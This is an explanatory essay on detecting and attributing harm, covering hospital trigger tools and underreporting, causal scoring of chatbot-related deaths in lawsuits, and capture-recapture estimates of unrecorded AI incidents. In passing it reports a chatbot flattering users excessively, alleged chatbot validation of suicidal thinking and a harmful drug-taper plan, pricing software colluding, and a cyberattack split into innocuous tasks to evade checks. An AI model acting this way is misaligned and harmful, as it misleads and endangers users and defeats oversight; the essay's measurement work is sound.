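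How much harm reviewers find depends heavily on what they count. Classen and colleagues found harm in 33.2 per cent of admissions. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) combined eight earlier studies totalling 74,485 charts and found a median of 9.2 per cent. Classen and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to their broader definition, which did not require a harm to be preventable or to cause major disability. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) found that rates vary widely even among studies that use trigger tools.

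US government studies suggest that nurses and doctors don't just skip the minor injuries and report the serious ones. If they did, 4 per cent might be a reasonable share to report, because a broad definition of harm includes minor injuries.

### What the hospitals' own systems had recorded

The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice looked for harm in a national sample of patients and then asked the hospitals what they knew about it. The first sample was 780 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses searched their charts with a modified version of the Global Trigger Tool, coders checked for diagnoses not present on admission, and any patient who returned within 30 days got a closer look. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 harms.

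Investigators for HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) told each hospital about the harms that had happened there and asked whether its incident reporting system had a record of them. Hospitals answered about 293 harms. Staff had reported 40 of them (14 per cent), including 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled the patient.

As in the cockpit, the share depended on the kind of event.

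| Harm | Cases | Reported by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure ulcer (less severe stages) | 19 | 5 |
| Confusion or delirium from medication | 29 | 7 |
| Excessive bleeding from medication | 15 | 2 |
| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

Hospitals train their staff to report falls, which happen at a particular moment. Excess fluid is harder to recognise because it builds up over hours or days and leaves a patient breathless and swollen, much like one with a failing heart. Some hospital administrators worried that this imbalance in reporting drew money towards preventing falls and away from preventing harms that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

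Investigators also asked the hospitals why staff had not reported the other 253 harms. Hospitals said staff probably did not regard most of them, 62 per cent of the whole sample, as reportable. In these cases nobody had made a visible mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so often that people no longer commented on it, much as late turns at Schiphol had become normal to pilots and controllers. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the share of harms reported to only 38 per cent.

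The 14 per cent figure may be somewhat too low, because the investigators asked hospitals two years after the events, and a hospital worried about lawsuits might not admit to having a report on file.

Drug side effects were the largest group, and staff had reported 14 of the 111. Reports to drug regulators seem to be even less complete. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, compared voluntary reporting with other evidence and found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. Rofecoxib fits this pattern, since most reports of heart attacks arrived only after the drug was withdrawn.

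### Did reporting improve?

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Doctors and nurses found 299 harms, and the hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals had missed 49 per cent of harms, compared with 86 per cent ten years earlier.

The improvement is smaller than those two figures suggest. Hospitals had definitely recorded 94 of the 266 harms, or 35 per cent, which is still two and a half times the earlier share. The investigators could not establish whether hospitals had recorded another 16 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

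The improvement may have come from hospitals searching better while their staff reported as little as before. The later study covered "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", a broader description than the 2012 report used, and hospitals had most often picked up the 94 harms by reviewing records (54 per cent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 per cent). Hospitals were no more likely to have recorded severe harms than temporary ones.

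The reasons for missing harm had changed little. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) reports that in 46 per cent of missed cases staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in another 20 per cent the harm was hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease. In 16 per cent (18 according to Fierce Healthcare), recording such events was not the hospital's standard practice.

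The same data show that hospitals did not report most of the harms they were legally required to report. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), state or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded harms to an outside body, and they reported 5. State rules covered 8 of the harms, of which the hospitals reported one. They did not report two cases that contributed to a patient's death. Confusion about the rules probably played a part. Staff at one hospital did not report a gut infection because they thought the patient had arrived with it, but the investigators' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

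Hospitals also made 7 voluntary reports. So 12 of the 266 harms, or 4.5 per cent, are known to have reached an outside body, excluding confidential reports to patient safety organisations. This rate is low even though hospitals have trained staff, written records and a duty to track harm.

### Can the reviewers be trusted?

All of these shares depend on reviewers having identified the harms correctly, and reviewers disagree fairly often. The Estonian study cites a review of research on the tool in which reviewers agreed in 83 to 94 per cent of cases, but two people can often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It averaged 0.65 in that review.

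To see what 0.65 means, suppose that two reviewers each find harm in a third of the charts. If they were guessing, they would agree on about 56 per cent of charts, since (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.56. A kappa of 0.65 then corresponds to agreement on

0.56 + 0.65 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.84,

or 84 charts in 100. Of the 33 charts in which the first reviewer finds harm, the second would find harm in about 25. The two would disagree about many individual patients and still arrive at the same overall rate. Disagreement of this kind is therefore a bigger problem for someone investigating a particular case than for someone estimating how common harm is.

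Hindsight could distort the results more, because it biases reviewers in one direction. A doctor who knows that the patient died may see a mistake in a decision that was reasonable at the time. This matters most when reviewers judge whether a harm was preventable, and those judgements vary a good deal. Doctors working for HHS OIG thought better care could have prevented 43 per cent of the harms from 2018, while the Mexican reviewers put the figure for their patients at 73 per cent. Classen and colleagues did not judge preventability. Hindsight has less influence on whether reviewers find that a patient received naloxone or had a second operation, so the number of harms is probably more reliable than the number judged preventable.

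Reviewers can also miss harms. A chart contains only what somebody wrote down, and Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care as it happens find more harm than those who read about it later. The list of triggers also misses some harms. In *Global Assessment of Pediatric Patient Safety Tool for identifying safety incidents*, a study of 240 mostly paediatric charts, doctors confirmed 55 harms but linked triggers to only 32. Reviewers who stopped reading whenever they saw no trigger would have missed many of the rest. The true amount of harm is therefore probably higher than the reviews suggest, and the share that staff reported is probably lower.

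The last objection to record review is the time it takes. Twenty charts at 20 minutes each come to under seven hours a month for each reviewer, which a large hospital can manage. A team in Sicily still found the work labour-intensive, particularly with paper charts, according to *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method*. Checking every patient, for example to find harms in time to treat them, would take too many staff hours.

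Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, reviewed attempts to run triggers automatically, which could alert staff early enough to step in. Classen and colleagues measured the accuracy of two simpler automated searches that read only discharge codes, the Patient Safety Indicators and a search that uses many more codes. The second found 46.6 per cent of the harmed patients and correctly identified 90.1 per cent of the others as unharmed.

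In a hospital where a third of patients suffer harm, the second search would flag about 155 of the 333 harmed patients in every 1,000, and 66 of the 667 unharmed ones. Its positive predictive value would be 155/221, or 70 per cent. This is very good for such a crude method, largely because the harm is so common. Anthropic's search for break-ins lacked this advantage because break-ins are rare.

A language model could read the nurses' and doctors' notes as well as the codes, so it would probably miss fewer harms. Before relying on one, a hospital would need to test it as Classen and colleagues tested the tool, against a full review by people who had not seen the model's results.

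### Triggers in an AI log

Companies that run AI systems could look for the response to a harm instead of the harm itself, as hospitals do. Nobody has shown that the following triggers work, but each has a counterpart in hospitals.

| Hospital trigger | Possible trigger in an AI log |
|---|---|
| Antidote, such as naloxone | Someone restores files from a backup soon after an AI agent has worked on them |
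| Order to stop a medicine | A user cancels a task midway or withdraws the agent's permissions |
| Worsening test results | A user's conversations with a companion chatbot become longer and later at night |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | A user comes back to the same subject days later and says that the advice was wrong |

The first two should be easiest to search for, because the software records the actions automatically. The third is much more like the slow harms that hospital staff overlook, and searching for it would flag many people who simply work night shifts.

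A reviewer following up a trigger in a chat log would have much less evidence than one reading a hospital chart. Nurses, laboratories and several doctors all add to a chart, so it contains evidence from people other than whoever caused the harm, while a chat log contains only what the user typed and what the system replied. The chart also continues after the mistake. Even so, about 5 per cent of harms in the 2008 sample became apparent only after the patient had gone home, and hospitals said that their reporting systems were unlikely to catch those. Nearly all harm from chatbot advice would become apparent only after the conversation ended, as in the case of the man with chest pain. A person may also use several companies' chatbots, and no company would hold all the logs.

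An AI company would also have to decide in advance what counts as harm. Hospital staff still disagree about this after decades of practice, and the agencies responsible for American hospitals agreed only in 2025 to work on common definitions. AI companies have even less guidance for deciding, for example, whether a chatbot harmed someone by flattering them into a bad decision.

The method carries over best where an AI system works inside an institution that already follows people over time. If software that writes up consultations records ten times the right dose of insulin and a nurse gives it, the patient's blood sugar will fall dangerously low and someone will treat it with glucose. That treatment will be in the chart, so a trigger review could find the harm even if no one suspected the software. The reviewer would also need to know which parts of the chart the software wrote.

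## Deciding whether an AI system caused a harm

A trigger review may find that a nurse gave a tenfold overdose of insulin, but this does not establish whether the note-writing software caused it. People who disagree about the cause are often making claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is presence, which means the hospital was using the software when the harm happened. Contribution is a stronger claim, that the software helped to cause the harm, for example by writing the wrong dose in the note that the nurse followed. The strongest is counterfactual cause, which means the harm would not have happened without the software. Suppose the doctor dictated the wrong dose by mistake and the software transcribed it accurately. The software contributed to the harm, because the nurse read the dose in its note. But it was not a counterfactual cause, because a typist would have written the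 same dose and the patient would have been harmed in the same way.

That conclusion depends on comparing the software with a typist. If the hospital could have bought software that flagged unusually large doses, the product it chose did make a difference.

Public records use different thresholds for linking an AI system to a harm. The AI Incident Database accepts an allegation that a system was "implicated", according to Paeth and colleagues, so the system's presence can be enough. The EU's wording for serious incidents, "directly or indirectly", is closer to requiring that the system contributed to the harm. Annex 13, the international rules on air accidents, separates the causes of an accident from contributing factors, whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe.

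### How investigators find the cause of a crash

On 17 January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 arriving from Beijing lost power close to Heathrow and hit the ground short of the runway. Everyone aboard survived. The recorders showed that the fuel valves had opened wide when the engines needed more thrust, but that the flow of fuel had stayed low. Marks inside the fuel pumps suggested that something upstream had restricted the supply, but investigators found no blockage in the wreckage.

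Investigators suspected ice because it would have melted before anyone looked. Engineers pumped cold fuel containing a little water through test rigs and found that ice could collect inside the pipes, break loose and block a heat exchanger. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch also compared data from the flight with data from many thousands of other 777 flights, and concluded that ice had probably starved the engines of fuel.

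In an AI case, the chat log can serve the purpose that flight recorders serve in a crash investigation. If the developer has kept the model, running it again on the same input can take the place of a test rig. But there is usually no independent investigator with the power to demand the log or a rerun. Nobody can rerun the decision of the person who read the chatbot's messages, either. Crash investigators have similar trouble with human decisions. In the Air India crash, the recorders showed that the fuel switches moved but not why.

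Even a developer with all the records may not find a definite cause. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, and the new version flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues note that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company said that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but "may have played a part" in the flattery when combined.

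### Scoring a single case

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. One widely used tool is the Naranjo scale, which the pharmacologist Cláudio Naranjo and his colleagues published in 1981. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 that it probably did, 1 to 4 that it possibly did, and 0 or less that the link is doubtful.

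The table applies the scale to the 2025 suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents are suing OpenAI. The scale was not designed for chatbots, so the table only illustrates where evidence is lacking.

| Question | Yes / no | Answer in this case | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of the reaction? | +1 / 0 | No, other lawsuits contain unproven allegations | 0 |
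| Did the reaction follow the drug? | +2 / −1 | Yes, he died after using ChatGPT | +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping? | +1 / 0 | Unanswerable after a death | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient resumed the drug? | +2 / −1 | Unanswerable | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | Disputed | −1 or +2 |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Unanswerable | 0 |
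| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | No equivalent | 0 |
| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Unclear, since distress may itself increase use | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 / 0 | Unknown | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 / 0 | Yes, the death is certain | +1 |

The total is 2 ("possible") or 5 ("probable"), depending on the answer to the question the two sides dispute. If the answers to the questions about earlier reports, dose and previous reactions all supported causation, the total would rise to 8 at most, so no evidence could make the case "definite". The score also depends on which event the assessor is judging. OpenAI says that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. If that is right and the assessor is judging what caused those thoughts, the score falls to about −1 ("doubtful").

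The World Health Organization's system relies on judgement instead of points. Its categories are certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (awaiting more data) and unassessable. A case is "possible" if the timing fits but an illness or another drug could also explain the event. On OpenAI's account, Raine's death would be rated no higher than "possible".

Survivors can answer more of the questions. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* describes a lawsuit over a 13-year-old, called "Emma" in court papers, whose parents say Google's Gemini chatbot helped her plan a suicide. She did not attempt it. Google responded that it connects people in crisis with real-world support. An assessor could find out whether Emma recovered after she stopped using Gemini, but her parents had learned of her distress by then, and their help might explain a recovery. Nobody could ethically give her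 the chatbot back to see whether she got worse.

### What a group can show about one person

Population studies offer a different way to estimate the chance that a product caused an individual's harm. Suppose that 20 in 100,000 people who don't use a product suffer some harm in a year, compared with 30 in 100,000 similar people who do. The relative risk, RR, is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it, here 30/20 = 1.5. About 20 of the 30 harmed users would have come to harm anyway, so the probability that the product caused any one user's harm is

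(RR − 1)/RR = (1.5 − 1)/1.5 = 1/3.

For rofecoxib, the painkiller that raised the odds of serious heart disease by 59 per cent, the formula gives about 37 per cent. The result passes 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2. Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A court that relied on this figure alone would therefore reject every claim at a relative risk of 1.5, although a third of them would be justified, and accept every claim at a relative risk of 3, although a third of the claimants would have come to harm anyway.

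The formula gives a minimum if the product also protects some people. A chatbot may well talk one person out of suicide and make another more likely to attempt it. If it prevented 10 of the 20 deaths that would otherwise have happened and caused 20 others, the total would still be 30 and the relative risk still 1.5. But the chatbot would have caused two-thirds of the deaths among its users, rather than the one-third given by the formula.

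A larger problem is that nobody has a good estimate of the relative risk for chatbots and suicide, because distressed people may turn to chatbots more often. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of 100,000 are distressed, and 1 per cent of them harm themselves in a year, compared with 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Half of the distressed people and a tenth of the others use a chatbot, which has no effect on self-harm. Of the 14,000 users, 59 harm themselves, as do 131 of the 86,000 non-users. The apparent relative risk is about 2.8, and applying the formula would wrongly attribute 64 per cent of the cases among users to the chatbot.

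Many people who die by suicide will also have used ChatGPT by coincidence. The families' lawyers put its weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025, or about a fifth of the population. Roughly 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if users died at the same rate as everyone else, nearly 10,000 of them would be ChatGPT users. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5 per cent, it would cause almost 500 additional deaths a year, but the probability that it caused any one death would be under 5 per cent. If it lowered their risk by the same amount, nobody could identify the people it had saved.

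### The lawsuits over chatbots

Lawyers are arguing over cause in dozens of cases against OpenAI. Many make claims similar to those in the petition that asked a judge to handle the first group together, which is attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The families say that ChatGPT was built to foster dependence by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, affirming whatever users felt and being available at any hour. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing it without adequate testing or warnings.

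In the Raine case, both sides rely on the same chat history. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, Raine's parents say the logs show ChatGPT validating his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that a full reading shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company says he described several years of earlier suicidal thoughts and the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blames his misuse of the product. Both descriptions of the logs could be accurate, but they don't establish what he would have done without ChatGPT.

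The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, say that he had no earlier mental health problems. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months. The family says a police investigation found no history of mental illness and named his long, personalised conversations with AI as a contributing factor. These findings would rule out earlier mental illness as an explanation, but they describe the conversations only as a contributing factor, and the report of them comes from the family's side of the case.

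A third case has much better physical evidence. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her anti-seizure drug. Her parents say GPT-4o drew up a schedule that cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. A postmortem test found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level in its usual range.

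The link between stopping the drug and dying therefore looks fairly strong, although people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine. The link between the chatbot and her decision is uncertain. Wan wanted to reduce the dose because she thought the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews, so she might have done so without ChatGPT. But she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, which suggests that firm advice against it might have changed her mind. The family's lawyers compare ChatGPT with a safer version of itself, arguing that OpenAI could have made advice on prescription drugs a firm limit, as it had with reproducing copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model was an older one it had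 since withdrawn.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined twelve of the cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the move, and the Raines had opposed it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists more suits that followed, with 13 complaints from two days in October, including separate suits by eight states. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

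The courts may never have to decide what caused the deaths. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, which they can probably prove without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A private case can settle or fail on a point of law.

In February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a secondary school. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting. The company makes three arguments that do not require the court to decide whether ChatGPT caused the harm: that freedom of speech protects chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police.

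The plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI did not warn the Canadian authorities about the user. Its safety system had flagged the user's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025. The plaintiffs say two employees had recommended telling the authorities. Deciding whether a warning would have prevented the shooting means guessing what the police would have done over the following eight months. OpenAI says none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account had dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three by November 2025. It also wants the full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation. On 17 December the judge is due to consider a request to open the records.

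### The Horizon scandal

For about two decades, people in Britain took the blame for faulty software. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, was an accounting system without any AI. When its records showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran it. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of stealing between 1999 and 2015, and that many more made up the supposed shortfalls from their savings. At least seven people have died by suicide, according to *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026).

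Horizon recorded the shortfalls in detail, so they were easy to detect. The failure was in identifying their cause. Each subpostmaster saw only their own accounts, like the rejected applicants in the credit-scoring case. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence of faults.

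Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* dates the first public exposure to 2009, when the magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters. The Post Office later hired independent forensic investigators, Second Sight, and dismissed them in 2015. It then spent more than £100 million fighting a High Court case that a group of subpostmasters brought.

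That case forced the disclosure of Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, and in December 2019 the judge found that faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing and had done so. Courts started to quash convictions the following year. Most of the remaining victims had to wait until Parliament overturned their convictions by law, after an ITV drama in January 2024 caused public outrage.

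Comparing shortfalls before and after each branch installed Horizon might have raised the alarm much earlier, because so many subpostmasters were unlikely to have become thieves at the same time. There also turned out to be far more victims than convictions. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has now ordered an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

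### Blaming AI for something else

People also sometimes blame an AI system for a harm it did not cause. In April 2021 a Tesla hit a tree near Houston, Texas, and two men died. A local police official said he was certain that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and news reports suggested that the car's Autopilot system was in control. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that a driver had been at the wheel. Data from the damaged crash recorder showed that somebody had pressed the accelerator hard, and tests with a similar car showed that automated steering was not available on that road. The board attributed the crash to speeding and impairment from alcohol and sedating medicines.

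Without a recorder, the first explanation of the crash might not have been corrected. An incident database that accepts allegations could reasonably have listed the crash on the day of the first reports, and its editors would then have had to notice the correction nearly two years later to update the entry.

In some chatbot cases, nobody has established that the harm occurred. One man is suing OpenAI because he says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. In other cases, the direction of cause is unclear. Hindustan Times mentions a man in Belfast who reportedly killed his wife after hours of conversation with ChatGPT, believing that robots were taking over the world. The conversations may have fed his delusion, but he may also have kept talking to ChatGPT because of the delusion.

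People also have reasons to blame the wrong party. A driver who has killed someone might prefer to blame the car's software, and a developer facing a lawsuit might prefer to blame the user.

### When several systems are involved

Asking whether a harm would have happened without an AI system can give odd results when several systems act together. Suppose two shops each use software that sets prices by following the other shop's. Customers pay £1 million too much, but the increase would not have happened without both programs. By this test, each program caused the whole loss, so adding the two effects would give £2 million.

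Now suppose there are three shops, and any two of the programs are enough to keep prices high. Removing any one program changes nothing, so by the same test none of them caused the loss. Economists sometimes divide the effect among the programs by imagining that they join one at a time. Prices rise when the second joins, and each program is second in a third of the possible orders, so each is assigned a third of the effect.

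That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it requires knowing that all three programs were involved. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. They also describe a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its organisers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, so someone who checked each task separately could have found nothing wrong.

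### What would settle the question

The first requirement is a complete set of chat logs that someone other than the defendant can read. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI refers to a record of over 10,000 messages and the Canadian plaintiffs to one of over 29,000, possibly because one side is counting only the user's messages.

Investigators could then replay the conversation by giving the same model the same messages, stored memories of the user and standing instructions from the developer. Chatbots usually vary their answers at random, so one replay would prove little. If the model proposed a dangerous drug schedule in 70 of 100 replays and a version with a stricter rule did so in 2, that would be good evidence that the missing rule mattered. Investigators would also need access to the right model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, a day after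 Wan is thought to have died, so outsiders can no longer run that test unless the company has kept a copy and lets them use it.

A replay shows how the chatbot would have answered, but not how the person would have reacted to a different answer. Estimating that requires comparison groups. The random assignment in the biology trial is the best model, and a company could copy it by releasing a new safeguard, such as alerts to parents, to a random half of eligible accounts first. If 10 in 100,000 users with the safeguard and 15 in 100,000 without it would die by suicide in a year, the trial would need about 780,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The largest chatbot companies have enough users for that, but they normally have no way of knowing which users have died.

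## Estimating the number of events nobody recorded

Courts and investigators can only look for the cause of a harm that somebody has noticed. Statisticians can estimate how many harms went unnoticed in several ways. Each method needs a reliable fact about the search, such as how often two separate searches find the same case, or how many records a reviewer read.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and later catching some more. If a fifth of the second catch is tagged, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same method, *capture-recapture*, on lists of patients.

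Suppose a charity has recorded 200 cases of harmful medical advice from chatbots in one country in one year. The health regulator has separately recorded 150, and 30 cases are on both lists. The charity therefore has 20 per cent of the regulator's cases. If it also has 20 per cent of all the cases, the total is

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The lists contain 320 different cases, so about 680 cases are on neither. The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's correction, which gives (201 × 151)/31 − 1 = 978. The 95 per cent range is wide, roughly 700 to 1,260, because the estimate depends on an overlap of only 30 cases. Chapman's formula gives a number even with no overlap, but it can be absurd. It gives 12,779 harms among 795 patients for the hospital study in which the trigger tool and the discharge codes apparently had no harms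 in common.

The method relies on five assumptions:

- Being on one list does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other.
- Every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list.
- Both lists cover the same place, period and kind of harm.
- The analyst can tell when two entries describe the same case.
- Every entry is a real case.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, point out that analysts generally cannot check from the data whether the lists are independent. Getting this wrong can ruin the estimate. Suppose the charity and the regulator both collect their cases from the same newspapers. There are still 1,000 cases, and the lists still have 200 and 150 entries, but now they share 100. The formula gives

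200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

The lists now contain 250 different cases, so an analyst would conclude that they had missed only 50, when they had missed 750.

Two organisations that never look at the same source can also produce an estimate that is too low if some cases are much easier to find than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are dramatic, and each organisation finds 80 per cent of those but only 2 per cent of the rest. Each list has 98 cases, about 64 of them on both, and the estimate is about 150. A case that neither organisation could have found, for example because the patient never learned that the advice was wrong, does not affect the estimate.

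Other errors push the estimate up. If the analyst fails to recognise 10 of the 30 shared cases, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If 50 of the charity's 200 entries never happened, the false entries have raised the estimate by a third, from 150 × 150 / 30 = 750 to 1,000.

Researchers sometimes use the method despite these problems because lists that overlap too much usually give too low a total, which can still serve as a cautious estimate. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several lists to estimate how many deaths went unreported. The paper acknowledges that its model rests on untestable assumptions, but notes that this kind of overlap tends to underestimate the number of hidden deaths. The estimate can be treated as cautious only if false entries and missed matches are rare.

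### Why an aviation researcher dropped the method

Kolomiiets planned to use capture-recapture to estimate how many aviation accidents were missing from every list. This meant comparing a merged dataset, which combines records from 128 sources, with two well-known global compilations, the Flight Safety Foundation's Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. By the time the dataset was ready, however, it had absorbed both compilations, which supply the main record for 21,242 and 34,754 of its occurrences, respectively.

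When one list contains the other, the formula always gives the size of the larger list, however many cases are missing from both. If the regulator copied all 200 of the charity's cases and added 150 of its own, the lists would have 350 and 200 entries with 200 in common, and the estimate would be 350 × 200 / 200 = 350.

Statisticians can often allow for two lists that influence each other by adding a dependence term to their model. Kolomiiets explains that this would not have helped, because such a term relaxes the assumption that separate lists are independent but cannot turn part of a dataset into a separate list. Comparing the two compilations with each other instead would also be risky, since both often rewrite the same official reports.

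The three public AI incident databases have a similar problem, because they all rely mainly on the news. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three, they first joined records that cited the same article or carried the same AI Incident Database identifier. MIT's AI Incident Tracker is even less suitable as a second list, because it labels entries from the AI Incident Database.

Merging databases also tends to discard the overlap between them, which is needed to estimate how many incidents went unrecorded. Jiao and colleagues attribute each of their 1,331 incidents involving children to a single database, with 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Excluding duplicates was sensible for a study of what happens to children, but the three figures do not show how many incidents appeared in more than one database.

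Matching entries is harder for AI incidents than for air crashes, which have a date and a registration number. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed the language model that grouped their records to keep two records apart in doubtful cases, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. This suits a catalogue, but in a capture-recapture estimate each missed match reduces the overlap between lists and raises the estimated total.

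Dates make matching even harder. In the merged data, databases typically dated an incident 117 days after the harm began, where both dates were known. The OECD's monitor uses the publication date of a news report, so the same harm could appear under 2025 in one database and 2026 in another.

An estimate from the existing databases would therefore be pushed down by their shared sources and pushed up by missed matches. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the estimate could not be treated as a minimum.

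### What a third list adds

A third list can show that the first two overlap more than unrelated lists would. In the example where the charity and the regulator read the same newspapers, hospitals might have independently recorded 100 of the 1,000 cases, including 20 on the charity's list and 15 on the regulator's. If those two lists were unrelated, they would share about 20 × 15 / 100 = 3 of the hospital cases, but they share 10.

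The analyst can then combine the charity's and the regulator's lists into one list of 250 cases. It includes 25 of the 100 hospital cases, so the estimate is

250 × 100 / 25 = 1,000,

which is correct.

This works only because the hospitals found their cases in a different way. If the third list also came from newspapers and 80 of its 100 cases were already on the other two, the estimate would be 250 × 100 / 80, or about 313. The three lists would seem to confirm one another, but the estimate would be less than a third of the true number.

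More elaborate models do not solve this problem. With three lists, a case can appear in seven combinations, such as on the charity's list only or on all three. A model that allows each pair of lists to be related has seven unknowns, so it normally fits the seven counts perfectly whether it is right or wrong. It also has to assume that the three lists are not related beyond those pairs, and the data cannot show whether that is true.

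Some records of AI harm do not come from news reports. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combines five public sources on the harm done by deepfakes, including fraud complaints to the FBI and reports to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material. These sources would be poor lists for capture-recapture because they cover different crimes, so an analyst could infer little from a small overlap about how many cases both had missed. The FBI's earlier reports also counted voice-cloning scams within a broader category of business fraud. Capture-recapture requires comparing individual cases, which is impossible with yearly totals alone.

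The posts on X that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected are a better candidate. Three rounds of removing duplicates reduced the 895 reports that met the evidence threshold to 698 incidents. The researchers accept that they may have merged some separate incidents and left some duplicates. A list to compare with theirs would have to cover the same kind of misbehaviour in the same months, and it would not be independent if its compilers also found their cases on X.

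### Reading a random sample

A company with a complete set of logs has a simpler option, which is to read some of them at random. Suppose it has a million conversations and reviewers find harm in 2 of 1,000 that they read. The estimate is

1,000,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 2,000.

This method does not require complaints or a second list, but it is imprecise. With only two cases found, the 95 per cent range runs from roughly 240 to 7,200. Narrowing it to about 20 per cent either way would take around 100 cases, which means reading some 50,000 conversations.

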